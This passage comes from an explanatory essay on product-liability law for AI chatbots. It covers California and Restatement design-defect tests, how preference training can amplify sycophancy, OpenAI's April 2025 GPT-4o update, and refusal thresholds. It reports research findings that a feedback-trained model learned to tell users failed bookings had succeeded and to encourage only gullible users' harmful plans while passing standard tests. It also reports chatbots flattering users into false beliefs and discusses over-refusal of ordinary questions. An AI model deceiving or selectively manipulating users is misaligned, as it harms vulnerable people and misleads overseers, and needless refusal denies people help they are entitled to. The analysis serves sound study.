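The factors correspond to terms in the inequality. Gravity is L, likelihood is p₀, cost is C, and the disadvantages are B together with any new dangers in p₁. Instruction 1204 differs from section 2(b) in who has the burden of proof. Under section 2(b), the plaintiff must persuade jurors that the left side is larger, while under instruction 1204 the manufacturer must persuade them that it is not. If jurors cannot tell, the manufacturer wins in states that follow section 2(b) and the plaintiff wins in California.

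Twerski and Henderson play this difference down. In 2009 they counted 25 states that required a reasonable alternative design, five of them by statute, and argued that plaintiffs elsewhere almost never reach a jury in an ordinary design case without one. They described California and similar states as applying essentially the same test in different words. They were assessing a rule they had drafted, and some states have probably changed their approach since, but the pattern they found is hard to dismiss. Even the plaintiff in Barker proposed an alternative, a loader with outriggers. But the pattern doesn't show which side loses when evidence about the alternative is thin, as it often will be for a retrained language model.

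Some states divide the burden of proof. According to Twerski and Henderson, a plaintiff in Arkansas must prove that a safer design exists and would work, but not that it was affordable. The manufacturer can then defeat the claim by showing that the cost was prohibitive.

Barker also allows jurors to judge a design with hindsight, so a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution can still lose. Section 2(b) covers only foreseeable risks. If a training objective produced a danger that nobody could have anticipated, the man would probably lose under section 2(b) and might win in California. Hindsight does not extend to the remedy, since instruction 1204 refers to what was feasible "at the time of manufacture". A training method that researchers invented a year after the model's release would not count. (When a company manufactured a chatbot that it updates every few weeks is a question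 that loaders never raised.)

The burden of proof and the use of hindsight together make California's rule stricter than ordinary negligence, even though jurors weigh much the same things. *Differentiating Strict Products Liability's Cost-Benefit Analysis from Negligence* (Rothstein and Coleman, 2022) argues more generally that courts can balance costs and benefits in several ways that require more of a manufacturer than reasonable care, although many lawyers think the two analyses are identical.

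California's rule helps a claim about training less than it appears to, however, because the man must still show that the design caused his injury before the burden shifts. He can do this easily if he defines the design as the whole chatbot, but the company can then count everything useful about the chatbot as a benefit. If he defines it as the equal weighting, the company has far fewer benefits to cite, but he has to connect the weighting to what the chatbot told him. For that he needs some evidence of what a differently trained model would have said, which is much of what section 2(b) would have required of him anyway.

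### Wade's seven factors

Many courts took their approach to risk and utility from a 1973 article by the law professor John Wade, who listed seven factors for deciding whether a product is unreasonably dangerous. New Jersey Courts' *5.40D-3 Design Defect* (1999), a model instruction for that state's judges, puts them in roughly these words:

1. the usefulness of the product, as designed, to the user and the public
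2. the likelihood and probable seriousness of injury
3. the availability of a substitute that meets the same need more safely
4. the manufacturer's ability to remove the danger without making the product less useful or too expensive
5. users' ability to avoid the danger by taking care
6. users' awareness of the danger, from general knowledge or warnings
7. the manufacturer's ability to spread the loss through its prices or insurance

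In New Jersey, the judge considers the seventh factor, not the jury. The fifth and sixth factors are not on California's list, and they could matter a lot for chatbots. A company would say that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes and that a careful person checks medical advice. Under the New Jersey notes, this is an objective question about the class of foreseeable users, not about what the particular plaintiff knew. So the man could not win on these factors just by proving that he was delusional. He would do better to prove that the company could foresee delusional users, who are less able to take care.

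Twerski and Henderson think Wade was wrong to treat a safer alternative as one factor among several. If no safer design was feasible, they argue, the plaintiff's real complaint is that the company sold this kind of product at all. The New Jersey notes report a related criticism, that the seven factors do not focus jurors precisely on the product and the proposed change. The first factor is the clearest example, because a juror who starts with ChatGPT's usefulness to the public as a whole may never consider how one reward signal was weighted.

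New Jersey now offers judges a simpler jury instruction. The plaintiff must prove that the safety gained from the proposed change was greater than its cost and any other disadvantages, including lost usefulness. The manufacturer has a complete defence if it proves that no practical and technically feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function.

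### Why the whole chatbot is not on trial

The inequality does not include the product's total value. In Rothstein and Coleman's example of a lawnmower without a safety guard, jurors weigh the risk of injury against the mower's lower price, lighter weight and better handling. They leave out the value of short grass, because people would have short grass with or without a guard.

Lawyers call this a marginal comparison, as opposed to an aggregate one. It prevents a company from excusing an easily avoidable danger by pointing to everything else its product does well. OpenAI could not set the man's time in intensive care against the essays and code that ChatGPT has helped people write, unless a different weighting would have made ChatGPT worse at those tasks. The comparison also protects the company, because the man cannot win by persuading jurors that chatbots as a whole have done more harm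 than good.

An aggregate comparison would let jurors condemn a whole category of products, which Twerski and Henderson say American courts have never done. Their main example is alcohol. Taking the alcohol out of whisky would make it safer for people who drink too much but destroy its value for the majority who don't. On this view, legislatures should decide whether society should have whisky. A New York court applied the same reasoning to cigarettes. The plaintiff proposed "light" cigarettes with less tar and nicotine as the safer design. A ruling for the plaintiff would have made every regular cigarette defective. The court dismissed the claim because light cigarettes were not a substitute for regular ones.

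The line between a design and a category is not always so firm. Missouri appeals courts allowed smokers' claims to succeed where there was evidence that tobacco companies had made specific design choices that could affect a smoker's health. One court found that this evidence went beyond an attack on cigarettes in general. Chatbot plaintiffs would likewise do better to argue that OpenAI gave users' approval too much weight than that it should not have sold a machine that talks to vulnerable people. The first argument challenges a specific choice, and changing that choice would leave a product still recognisable as ChatGPT. The bar on challenging a whole category is more of a threat to plaintiffs where the dangerous trait is what customers are paying for. The maker of a romantic companion app could argue that intimacy is as essential to its product as alcohol is to whisky.

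The Restatement's comments leave a narrow exception, under which a court might find a design "manifestly unreasonable", and so defective even without a safer alternative, if it is highly dangerous and has very little social value. Twerski and Henderson included this exception reluctantly, under pressure from critics, and were relieved to find that no court had used it to condemn a category of products in the following decade. A dissenting federal judge would have considered applying it to Black Talon bullets, which were designed to open into razor-sharp claws on impact. The Iowa Supreme Court refused to apply it to a trampoline.

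A general-purpose chatbot is far too useful to qualify, but one trained specifically to talk people into starving themselves might. In Barker, the Supreme Court of California expressly left open whether a very risky product could be defective even if no safer design was feasible, so a California plaintiff has slightly more room to argue that it can be.

### What ordinary consumers expect

The other test in Barker does not weigh risks against benefits. Under instruction 1203, reproduced in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a plaintiff wins if the product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected in a foreseeable use or misuse, and this failure was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm. The manufacturer cannot defend itself with expert testimony on risks and benefits. This helps explain why Plaintiff Magazine's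 *Products-liability jury instructions* calls instruction 1204 the tougher path for plaintiffs, even though 1204 puts the burden of proof on the defendant.

The California Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectations test in Soule v. General Motors (1994), a case about how well a car protected its driver in a collision. It reserved the test for cases where users' everyday experience shows that a design fell below minimum safety assumptions, whatever experts think of its merits. Ordinary people know that a car should not explode at a red light or catch fire in a two-mile-an-hour collision, but they do not know how its frame should behave in a particular kind of serious crash, so jurors in such a case must weigh risks and benefits. The court also refused to let experts tell jurors what a fully informed consumer would expect.

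Before a jury could apply the consumer expectations test to a chatbot, the judge would have to decide whether ordinary consumers can form minimum safety expectations about it. Technical complexity does not rule this out. According to the appellate decisions that the Judicial Council of California collects, the deciding factor is whether people can form expectations about the product in the circumstances of its failure. People can have a view about a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself without understanding reinforcement learning, which is presumably why the Raine family has pleaded the test. Jurors would apply the standard of a hypothetical reasonable consumer, so the personal expectations of the man with the tablets would not matter.

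There are good arguments on the other side. Chatbots are new and change quickly, and people use them for everything from recipes to companionship, so expectations may differ too much to set a common minimum. Many failures are also matters of degree. Most people would expect a chatbot not to tell a man outright to stop taking his heart tablets. It is much less clear what they would expect after a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot has been sympathetic and slightly too credulous, but has sometimes given sensible answers. Deciding how much it should have disagreed with him involves the kind of trade-off that Soule leaves to risk-utility balancing.

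The consumer-expectations test can also protect manufacturers. Maryland's highest court applied it in 2002 to a case in which a three-year-old boy had shot himself with his father's handgun. His family proposed several designs that a small child could not have fired, but the court barred the claim because the gun had worked as any consumer would expect. If the public comes to expect flattery from chatbots, a sycophantic model will meet consumer expectations. California avoids this result because Barker treats those expectations as a minimum, so a product that meets them can still fail the risk-benefit test.

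Bystanders are another difficulty. Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT, may have had no expectations of it. Ramakrishnan cites a federal appeals court that ruled against people injured when someone turned fertiliser into a weapon, because they had not shown that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. California courts, by contrast, treat anyone whose injury was reasonably foreseeable as a user of the product.

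Even states that follow section 2(b) have a similar rule for flagrant failures. Section 3 of the Restatement lets jurors infer a defect, without proof of an alternative design, when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes were not solely to blame. The standard illustration is a new aircraft whose wings fall off in normal flight. A chatbot that answered a request for a soup recipe with instructions for suicide would be a fair equivalent. The man's case is harder because the chatbot was responding to a suspicion he brought to it.

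Neither route requires the man to prove anything about how the company trained its model. This helps him greatly, but it means a verdict in his favour would establish only that the chatbot behaved unacceptably, not that the training objective was bad.

### One training choice under different rules

Suppose the man proves that the equal weighting was a substantial factor in what the chatbot told him, and that a model with 70% of the weight on medical soundness would probably have sent him to another doctor. Neither side has good evidence of how much usefulness other users would have lost with that model, so B is the only term in the inequality that isn't reasonably clear.

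| Rule | Who suffers from the missing evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2(b), as in Texas | The man | The company wins, perhaps before trial |
| New Jersey's safer-design instruction | The man | The company probably wins |
| Arkansas's divided burden | Mainly the company | The man probably reaches a jury |
| California's instruction 1204 | The company | The man wins |
| Consumer expectations alone | Neither, because B is irrelevant | It depends on what jurors think users expect |

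The chatbot, the weighting and the injury are the same in every row. If the company had run a careful experiment showing that the reweighted model was much less useful, it could win in California too. If the experiment had shown that users barely noticed the difference, the man could win in Texas. The choice of rule matters most when nobody has run the experiment, and California's rule gives companies a reason to run it.

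This also gives plaintiffs from elsewhere a reason to sue in California, where OpenAI is based. But a judge there may apply the law of the place where the user lived, or where the injury happened, instead of California's rule.

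## Rewarding what users prefer

The scores in the heart tablets example were invented. Real developers get many of their scores by showing human raters two answers to the same question and asking which is better. Because of the arithmetic that turns these choices into a reward, a mild preference among raters for answers that agree with the user can produce a chatbot that agrees with nearly everyone.

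### From choices to a reward

The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for ranking competitors from the results of their contests. It gives every answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to prefer either one. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees the tablets are poison, and 40% prefer the one that urges the man to ring another doctor. Under the formula, the agreeable answer's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers train the reward model on many such pairs, adjusting it so that its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The model can then score answers that no rater has seen. The formula doesn't account for raters'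 reasons, so a rater who chose an answer for its kindness counts the same as one who believed its false claim.

Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards high scores. With no restraint it tends to drift into odd answers that the reward model overrates, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL

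KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets the price of moving them. This problem has an exact solution. For any two answers to the same prompt,

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose the starting model gives the man the agreeable answer 20% of the time and the doctor answer 80% of the time, so the old odds are 1 to 4. With the gap of 0.41, the agreeable answer's share rises to about 65% if β is 0.2 and to 94% if β is 0.1. Real training only approximates the exact solution, but it shifts the answers in the same direction, so a 60–40 split among raters can produce a chatbot that almost always agrees. The strength of the penalty is therefore a design choice, as are the choice of raters and the weight given to their opinions.

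*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general version of this result. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Roughly, RLHF increases sycophancy if the starting model's answers that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than its other answers. In the paper's computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration tried.

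### When one signal outweighs another

When developers combine several reward signals, they multiply each by a weight and add the results. Suppose a primary signal, which reflects accuracy and safety, gives the agreeable answer 0.4 and the doctor answer 0.7. A new signal, which predicts how likely a user is to press thumbs-up, gives the agreeable answer 0.9 and the doctor answer 0.4.

| Reward used in training | Agree that the tablets are poison | Urge him to ring another doctor |
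|---|---|---|
| Primary signal alone | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Primary signal, plus thumbs-up at half weight | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Primary signal cut to 70% | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Primary signal cut to 70%, plus thumbs-up at half weight | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The doctor answer wins in the first three rows and loses in the fourth. Engineers who tested either change separately would see nothing wrong. Once the primary signal is weaker, adding the thumbs-up term reverses the result. (At full primary strength, the thumbs-up term would need a weight above 0.6 to do this by itself.)

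A signal's influence depends on its range as well as its weight. If the thumbs-up scores ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a weight of 0.1 would be enough for the agreeable answer to win in the first row. So a lawyer who obtains the weights in discovery will also need the range of each signal, and an expert to work out what the combination rewards.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Something like the case in the fourth row seems to have happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI often tests small training changes separately and then combines them into one updated model. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, including an additional reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened "our primary reward signal, which had been holding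 sycophancy in check".

OpenAI's tests before release gave little warning. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. None of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the test results and launched because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on users' approval, which the new reward signal had just trained the model to win.

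The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI's two accounts of the episode seem to differ on whether training on thumbs-up ratings was new. In the first, shorter account, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and describes the ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. In the longer one, it calls the thumbs-up signal an addition. Both could be true if earlier versions used the ratings in some other way. A plaintiff would want to know whether they did, because the safer alternative might be that earlier method rather than using no ratings at all.

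For a person injured that weekend, the previous version is an unusually good alternative design because it worked and OpenAI had been running it until days earlier. A person injured in March was already using that version, so they would need a different comparison. The rollback undid every change at once, so it cannot show that the thumbs-up signal was to blame. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment and reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without that signal.

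### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the same tendency in data that developers use. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the paired answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a logistic regression to find which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also rewarded truthfulness.

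No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but training amplifies small preferences. In the earlier calculation, with β at 0.1, a 56–44 preference for the agreeable answer would raise its probability from 20% to about 74%.

Sharma and colleagues then examined the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. They wrote or collected 266 common misconceptions and compared the model's scores for different replies to a user who held one. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This is probably partly because it scored fuller answers higher, since a correction with an explanation usually outscored the sycophantic reply. On the hardest misconceptions, however, the sycophantic reply outscored the explained correction 45% of the time. Human raters showed a similar pattern and became less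 reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

How much raters favor agreeable answers depends on who the raters are. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three datasets. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on rival models' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values.

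Much of this agreement was appropriate, because the user was right. It is more worrying when the user made an invalid claim about morals or other people. In those cases, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it. The comparison is imperfect because the datasets contain different conversations. Even so, the difference makes it hard for a company that chose whom to ask, and what to ask them, to argue that people simply want sycophancy.

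### Training on the user's own approval

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, whereas a thumbs-up comes from the chatbot's own user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on such ratings might do. They took a small Meta model that had already received safety training and trained it further on ratings from users simulated by other language models.

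Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style chats, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. As a booking assistant, it learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, because reporting the error led to poor ratings.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of simulated users reward harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training.

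This result is particularly relevant to the man with the heart tablets because a company could show a jury excellent average scores and still have trained a chatbot that was dangerous to people like him. The averages would also understate p₀, the chance of harm under the chosen design, because the danger falls on so few users.

However, Williams and colleagues ran no experiment with real people. They call their simulated users' feedback unrepresentative of real users in some settings, and they tested scenarios in which they expected trouble. They obtained similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. It is fair to conclude that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but it is much less clear how often it has done so in a commercial product.

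### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots take the user's side and what happens when they do. Across 11 leading models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge disputes, all chosen because the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong.

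They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read either a reply that endorsed their behaviour or one that did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a live chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to the other version, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

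Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and were 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot. A company that trains on ratings or return visits will therefore tend to reinforce the behaviour that misled participants. The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, and had no neutral condition because people tended to take neutral replies as support. They also involved ordinary quarrels, not delusions or suicide, and measured people's intentions more than their later conduct.

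Repeated agreement could do more damage than a single agreeable reply. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a long conversation mathematically. A user starts out giving a claim even odds of being true. In each round she voices an opinion, the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence, and she updates her belief exactly as probability theory requires. An impartial chatbot reports a fact chosen at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to invent it.

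Under the researchers' settings, each reply that supports a false belief multiplies the odds a trusting user gives it by 1.5, so the user becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once supporting replies outnumber opposing ones by 12. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Users almost never became that sure with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. The rate was significantly above the impartial baseline even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

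The study also tested two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced false convictions but did not eliminate them, because it could still choose which facts to mention. Telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but even a user who knew this and reasoned perfectly remained at some risk, unless the chatbot flattered her so often that she noticed. That remaining risk weakens the argument that a company could deal with sycophancy by warning users about it. The study is a simulation with parameters its authors picked, so it can show how a spiral might happen but not how many ChatGPT users have been through one.

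### Is preference training really the cause?

Many researchers have assumed that rewarding what users prefer makes models sycophantic, but the newest experiments suggest that it may be a smaller cause than they thought. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using the copies that developers had published from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the largest later increases, 11.7 points on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came from a final stage that rewards answers a computer can check.

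OpenAI could use this to argue that p₀ − p₁ is close to zero, because the chatbot would have endorsed the man's theory almost as often without the approval signal.

His lawyer would have some decent replies. The three models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their preference training used fixed sets of paired answers rather than ongoing ratings from live users. Much of their fine-tuning data also came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training, so the three models may have inherited the habit, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge they could not rule out. Developers also choose the fine-tuning examples, just as they choose the reward, so the finding may only move the defect to an earlier stage. The plaintiff would then have to challenge the selection of examples, which is a less obvious target than a number in a formula.

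Evidence about sycophancy before fine-tuning is also mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early study found sycophancy in models that had only been pre-trained, but that the finding did not hold for OpenAI's base models.

Some sycophancy comes from features such as memory rather than from training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question, much as a memory feature might, unwarranted agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI also says that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse. A family whose claim names both memory and sycophancy may find the part about memory easier to prove.

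### What a developer could do instead

The simplest alternative is to remove the approval signal or give it less weight. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thinks that "including thumbs up data at all is risky". The rollback is some evidence for this option, since the earlier version lacked the new signal and behaved better, but it also lacked the other changes. Removing the signal takes almost no computing, but reducing its weight keeps some of the information in users' ratings. In the table above, the doctor answer still ranks first at any thumbs-up weight below 0.6, if the primary signal keeps its full strength. But if Yang and colleagues are right about larger models too, neither change would remove most of the sycophancy.

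A developer could instead ask raters to judge what would serve the user in the long run. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and Cheng and colleagues also want objectives that account for more than the user's immediate reaction. The Community Alignment figures suggest that a different rating process can produce data with much less bias towards agreement, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Good raters would also be expensive. The crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' study had no stake in the misconceptions and still sometimes fell for well-written falsehoods, so judging advice about heart tablets might require a pharmacist. Asking users a few months later would be cheaper, but those who were flattered may well still be satisfied by then.

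Another option is to write down principles and have a second model score answers against them. This needs fewer human raters and gives a court something it can read, but the drafting can go wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 admirable-sounding values, such as empathy and supportiveness, because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and had an AI model write scoring instructions for each. Under the instructions for "social harmony", the scoring model was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on each set of instructions, and on a matching set that favoured the opposite value. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% with the original instructions and 36.9% with the opposing ones. Values picked at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

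Williams and colleagues had a judge model use a list of written principles to remove harmful conversations from a chatbot's training data. Such filters often reduced the harm, but none worked reliably. When one stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking. Mixing in ordinary safety data helped even less, including when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. GPT-4o became sycophantic even though OpenAI was already rewarding it for following a written specification that discouraged sycophancy.

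The most direct alternative is to measure sycophancy and subtract it from the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × (unwarranted agreement)

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest such penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. The resulting model is otherwise as close as possible to the one ordinary training would have produced. In the two-answer example, λ would be 0.41, which exactly cancels the raters' preference, and the agreeable answer would stay at 20%. The proposal is precise and modest, as a court would want an alternative design to be. But the penalty only prevents an increase. It leaves whatever sycophancy the model had at the start, which Yang and colleagues found may be most of the total.

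Sharma and colleagues tested a less expensive change by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the Claude 2 reward model scored it. When they used the scores to pick the best of up to 32 candidate answers, the chosen answers were consistently less sycophantic than those picked with the unmodified reward model. They changed how the system selected answers but did not retrain a chatbot, and they measured sycophancy, not how useful people found the answers.

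A penalty based on a crude measurement would punish the chatbot for agreeing with people who are right. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* proposes a test that avoids this. The tester gives the chatbot the same facts twice, changes only what the user seems to want to hear, and checks whether the conclusion changes. The tester then changes a fact that ought to matter and checks that the conclusion changes accordingly. A chatbot fails if it disagrees by default or gives in to the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. It matched the majority view of human judges on 92% of 299 examples. That is accurate enough to be useful in training, but a model that learned to target a few vulnerable users could still score well if the test conversations didn't include people like them.

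### What users would lose

A company would naturally argue in its defence that preference training supplies most of what makes a chatbot useful. People can recognise a clear explanation or a tactful reply even though nobody can write a formula for one, and their comparisons can teach a model to produce more. Even Sharma and colleagues, who document the faults of human feedback, accept its "clear utility" for building good assistants. It is harder to establish that preference training supplies most of a chatbot's usefulness, since supervised fine-tuning also teaches a model to answer questions properly.

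The defence is convincing against a plaintiff who wants no preference training at all, because that is like asking for whisky without the alcohol. It is much weaker against a plaintiff who wants one signal to count for less, because the comparison then excludes the benefits that both designs provide. OpenAI also found the earlier version of GPT-4o useful enough to restore.

The rest of users' enjoyment comes from the agreement itself. The higher ratings in Cheng and colleagues' study are evidence that people would like a chatbot less if it were less sycophantic, and a company could count this as part of B, the benefit that users lose. But participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest when it was only repeating their own view. Because they were praising it for a quality it didn't have, their ratings probably overstate what they would lose.

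Users might not have to give up much comfort either. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the warmth of a reply separately from whether it endorsed the user. Warm wording had no significant effect on how strongly participants believed they were in the right. In principle, a chatbot could therefore speak kindly to the man about his fear and still tell him to keep taking his tablets until he has spoken to another doctor. However, training a model to be warm may also make it more sycophantic.

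## Where a model starts to refuse

Less flattery would help the man with the heart tablets only if the chatbot also detected that he might be in danger. Its refusal threshold then determines whether it declines, redirects or limits its answer. Adam Raine's parents argue, in effect, that OpenAI set ChatGPT's threshold at the wrong level.

### Two kinds of mistake

Nearly all the people who ask a chatbot about the safe dose of a medicine are nurses, carers or patients puzzling over a label, but a few are thinking of harming themselves. The chatbot or its classifier can only estimate the risk from what each person has written, so lowering the threshold for refusal misses fewer people in danger but turns away more people with ordinary questions.

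In this invented example, a company collects 10,000 of these conversations, 100 of them from people in danger, and tries three thresholds. It then builds a better detector, which estimates the risk more accurately.

| Design | People in danger missed (of 100) | Harmless conversations refused (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector, high threshold | 40 | 50 |
| Original detector, medium threshold | 20 | 300 |
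| Original detector, low threshold | 5 | 1,500 |
| Better detector, medium threshold | 10 | 100 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 20 more people but makes the model refuse 250 more harmless conversations, or about 12 for each additional person caught. Lowering it from medium to low catches 15 more people and adds another 1,200 refusals, or 80 for each. A plaintiff who proposes a lower threshold therefore has to concede that it would burden other users. That burden counts as B in the risk-utility inequality, and jurors would have to decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable for each person rescued.

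The better detector makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the original did at the same setting. It is the stronger alternative design because the company cannot argue that it would have made the product worse for other users. The company can still dispute whether such a detector was feasible and what it would have cost.

Detection is hard partly because the dangerous cases are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A classifier that correctly judged 99% of worrying messages and 99% of harmless ones would catch 495 of the 500 worrying messages in every million. It would also flag 9,995 harmless ones, about 20 false alarms for each true one. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, and accepts some false alarms to find a useful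 share of the people at risk.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the chatbot does next. If it answers a nurse's question and adds a helpline number, she loses very little, but if it flatly refuses, she has to look elsewhere. *OR-Bench* (2024), a large test of over-refusal, describes refusal as "a false binary" for this reason.

### How training sets the threshold

A classifier's threshold can be a number that an engineer sets. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was. OpenAI said it was "tuning those thresholds".

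Nobody types such a number into the model itself, where the threshold emerges from the fine-tuning examples and from the sizes of the rewards and penalties. Suppose a helpful answer to a harmless request earns 1 point, a harmful answer to a dangerous request loses 9, and a refusal earns nothing. If the chance that a request is dangerous is q, answering earns on average

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 9

This is positive only when q is below 10%, so training favours refusing anything riskier. If a harmful answer loses 99 points instead, the cut-off falls to 1%. Real training is more complicated, but a developer who chooses the penalties also sets a threshold for refusal, perhaps without realising it.

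*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of the harm models do by withholding medical help, criticises rewards that penalise dangerous content heavily and omissions hardly at all. A model trained on them learns that refusing is likely to score better. In the example above, deducting 2 points for refusing a harmless request would raise the cut-off from 10% to 25%.

Some evidence suggests that these choices matter more than the underlying model. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 models with public parameters and found that refusal behavior stayed fairly stable within a developer's family of models, across sizes and generations, and differed more between families. They attribute this to post-training objectives, although they had too few generations of each family for the difference to reach statistical significance.

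### When risk builds up slowly

A threshold applied to each message separately works best when someone announces a crisis. Suppose a system intervenes when a message scores 60 out of 100 for risk. A student who mentions in separate messages over an afternoon that she isn't sleeping, has stopped eating properly and no longer sees her friends might score 20 each time and never trigger an intervention.

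Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested this with three experienced mental health support workers. They scripted an everyday conversation of 21 user messages and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, none of which amounted to a crisis by itself. One version put all five signs in the last message, and the other spread them out, with one in every fifth message. Two of the support workers decided how strong a response each case needed, from gently suggesting help to putting the user's safety before the task. Spreading the signs out almost never changed the response they expected.

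GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in 59% of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3% when they were spread out. Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick also fell to between 3% and 6%. Claude Opus 5 fell only from 97% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 68% to 59%, which suggests that the problem is at least partly a matter of design. The standard was demanding, since GPT-5.5 still suggested some kind of support in 71% of the conversations where the signs were spread out. Peart and colleagues also tested the models without the system prompts, classifiers and memory that consumer products add.

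In August 2025, OpenAI admitted a different weakness: ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide helpline when a user first mentions his intentions, yet many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented, even though the evidence of danger was plain from the start.

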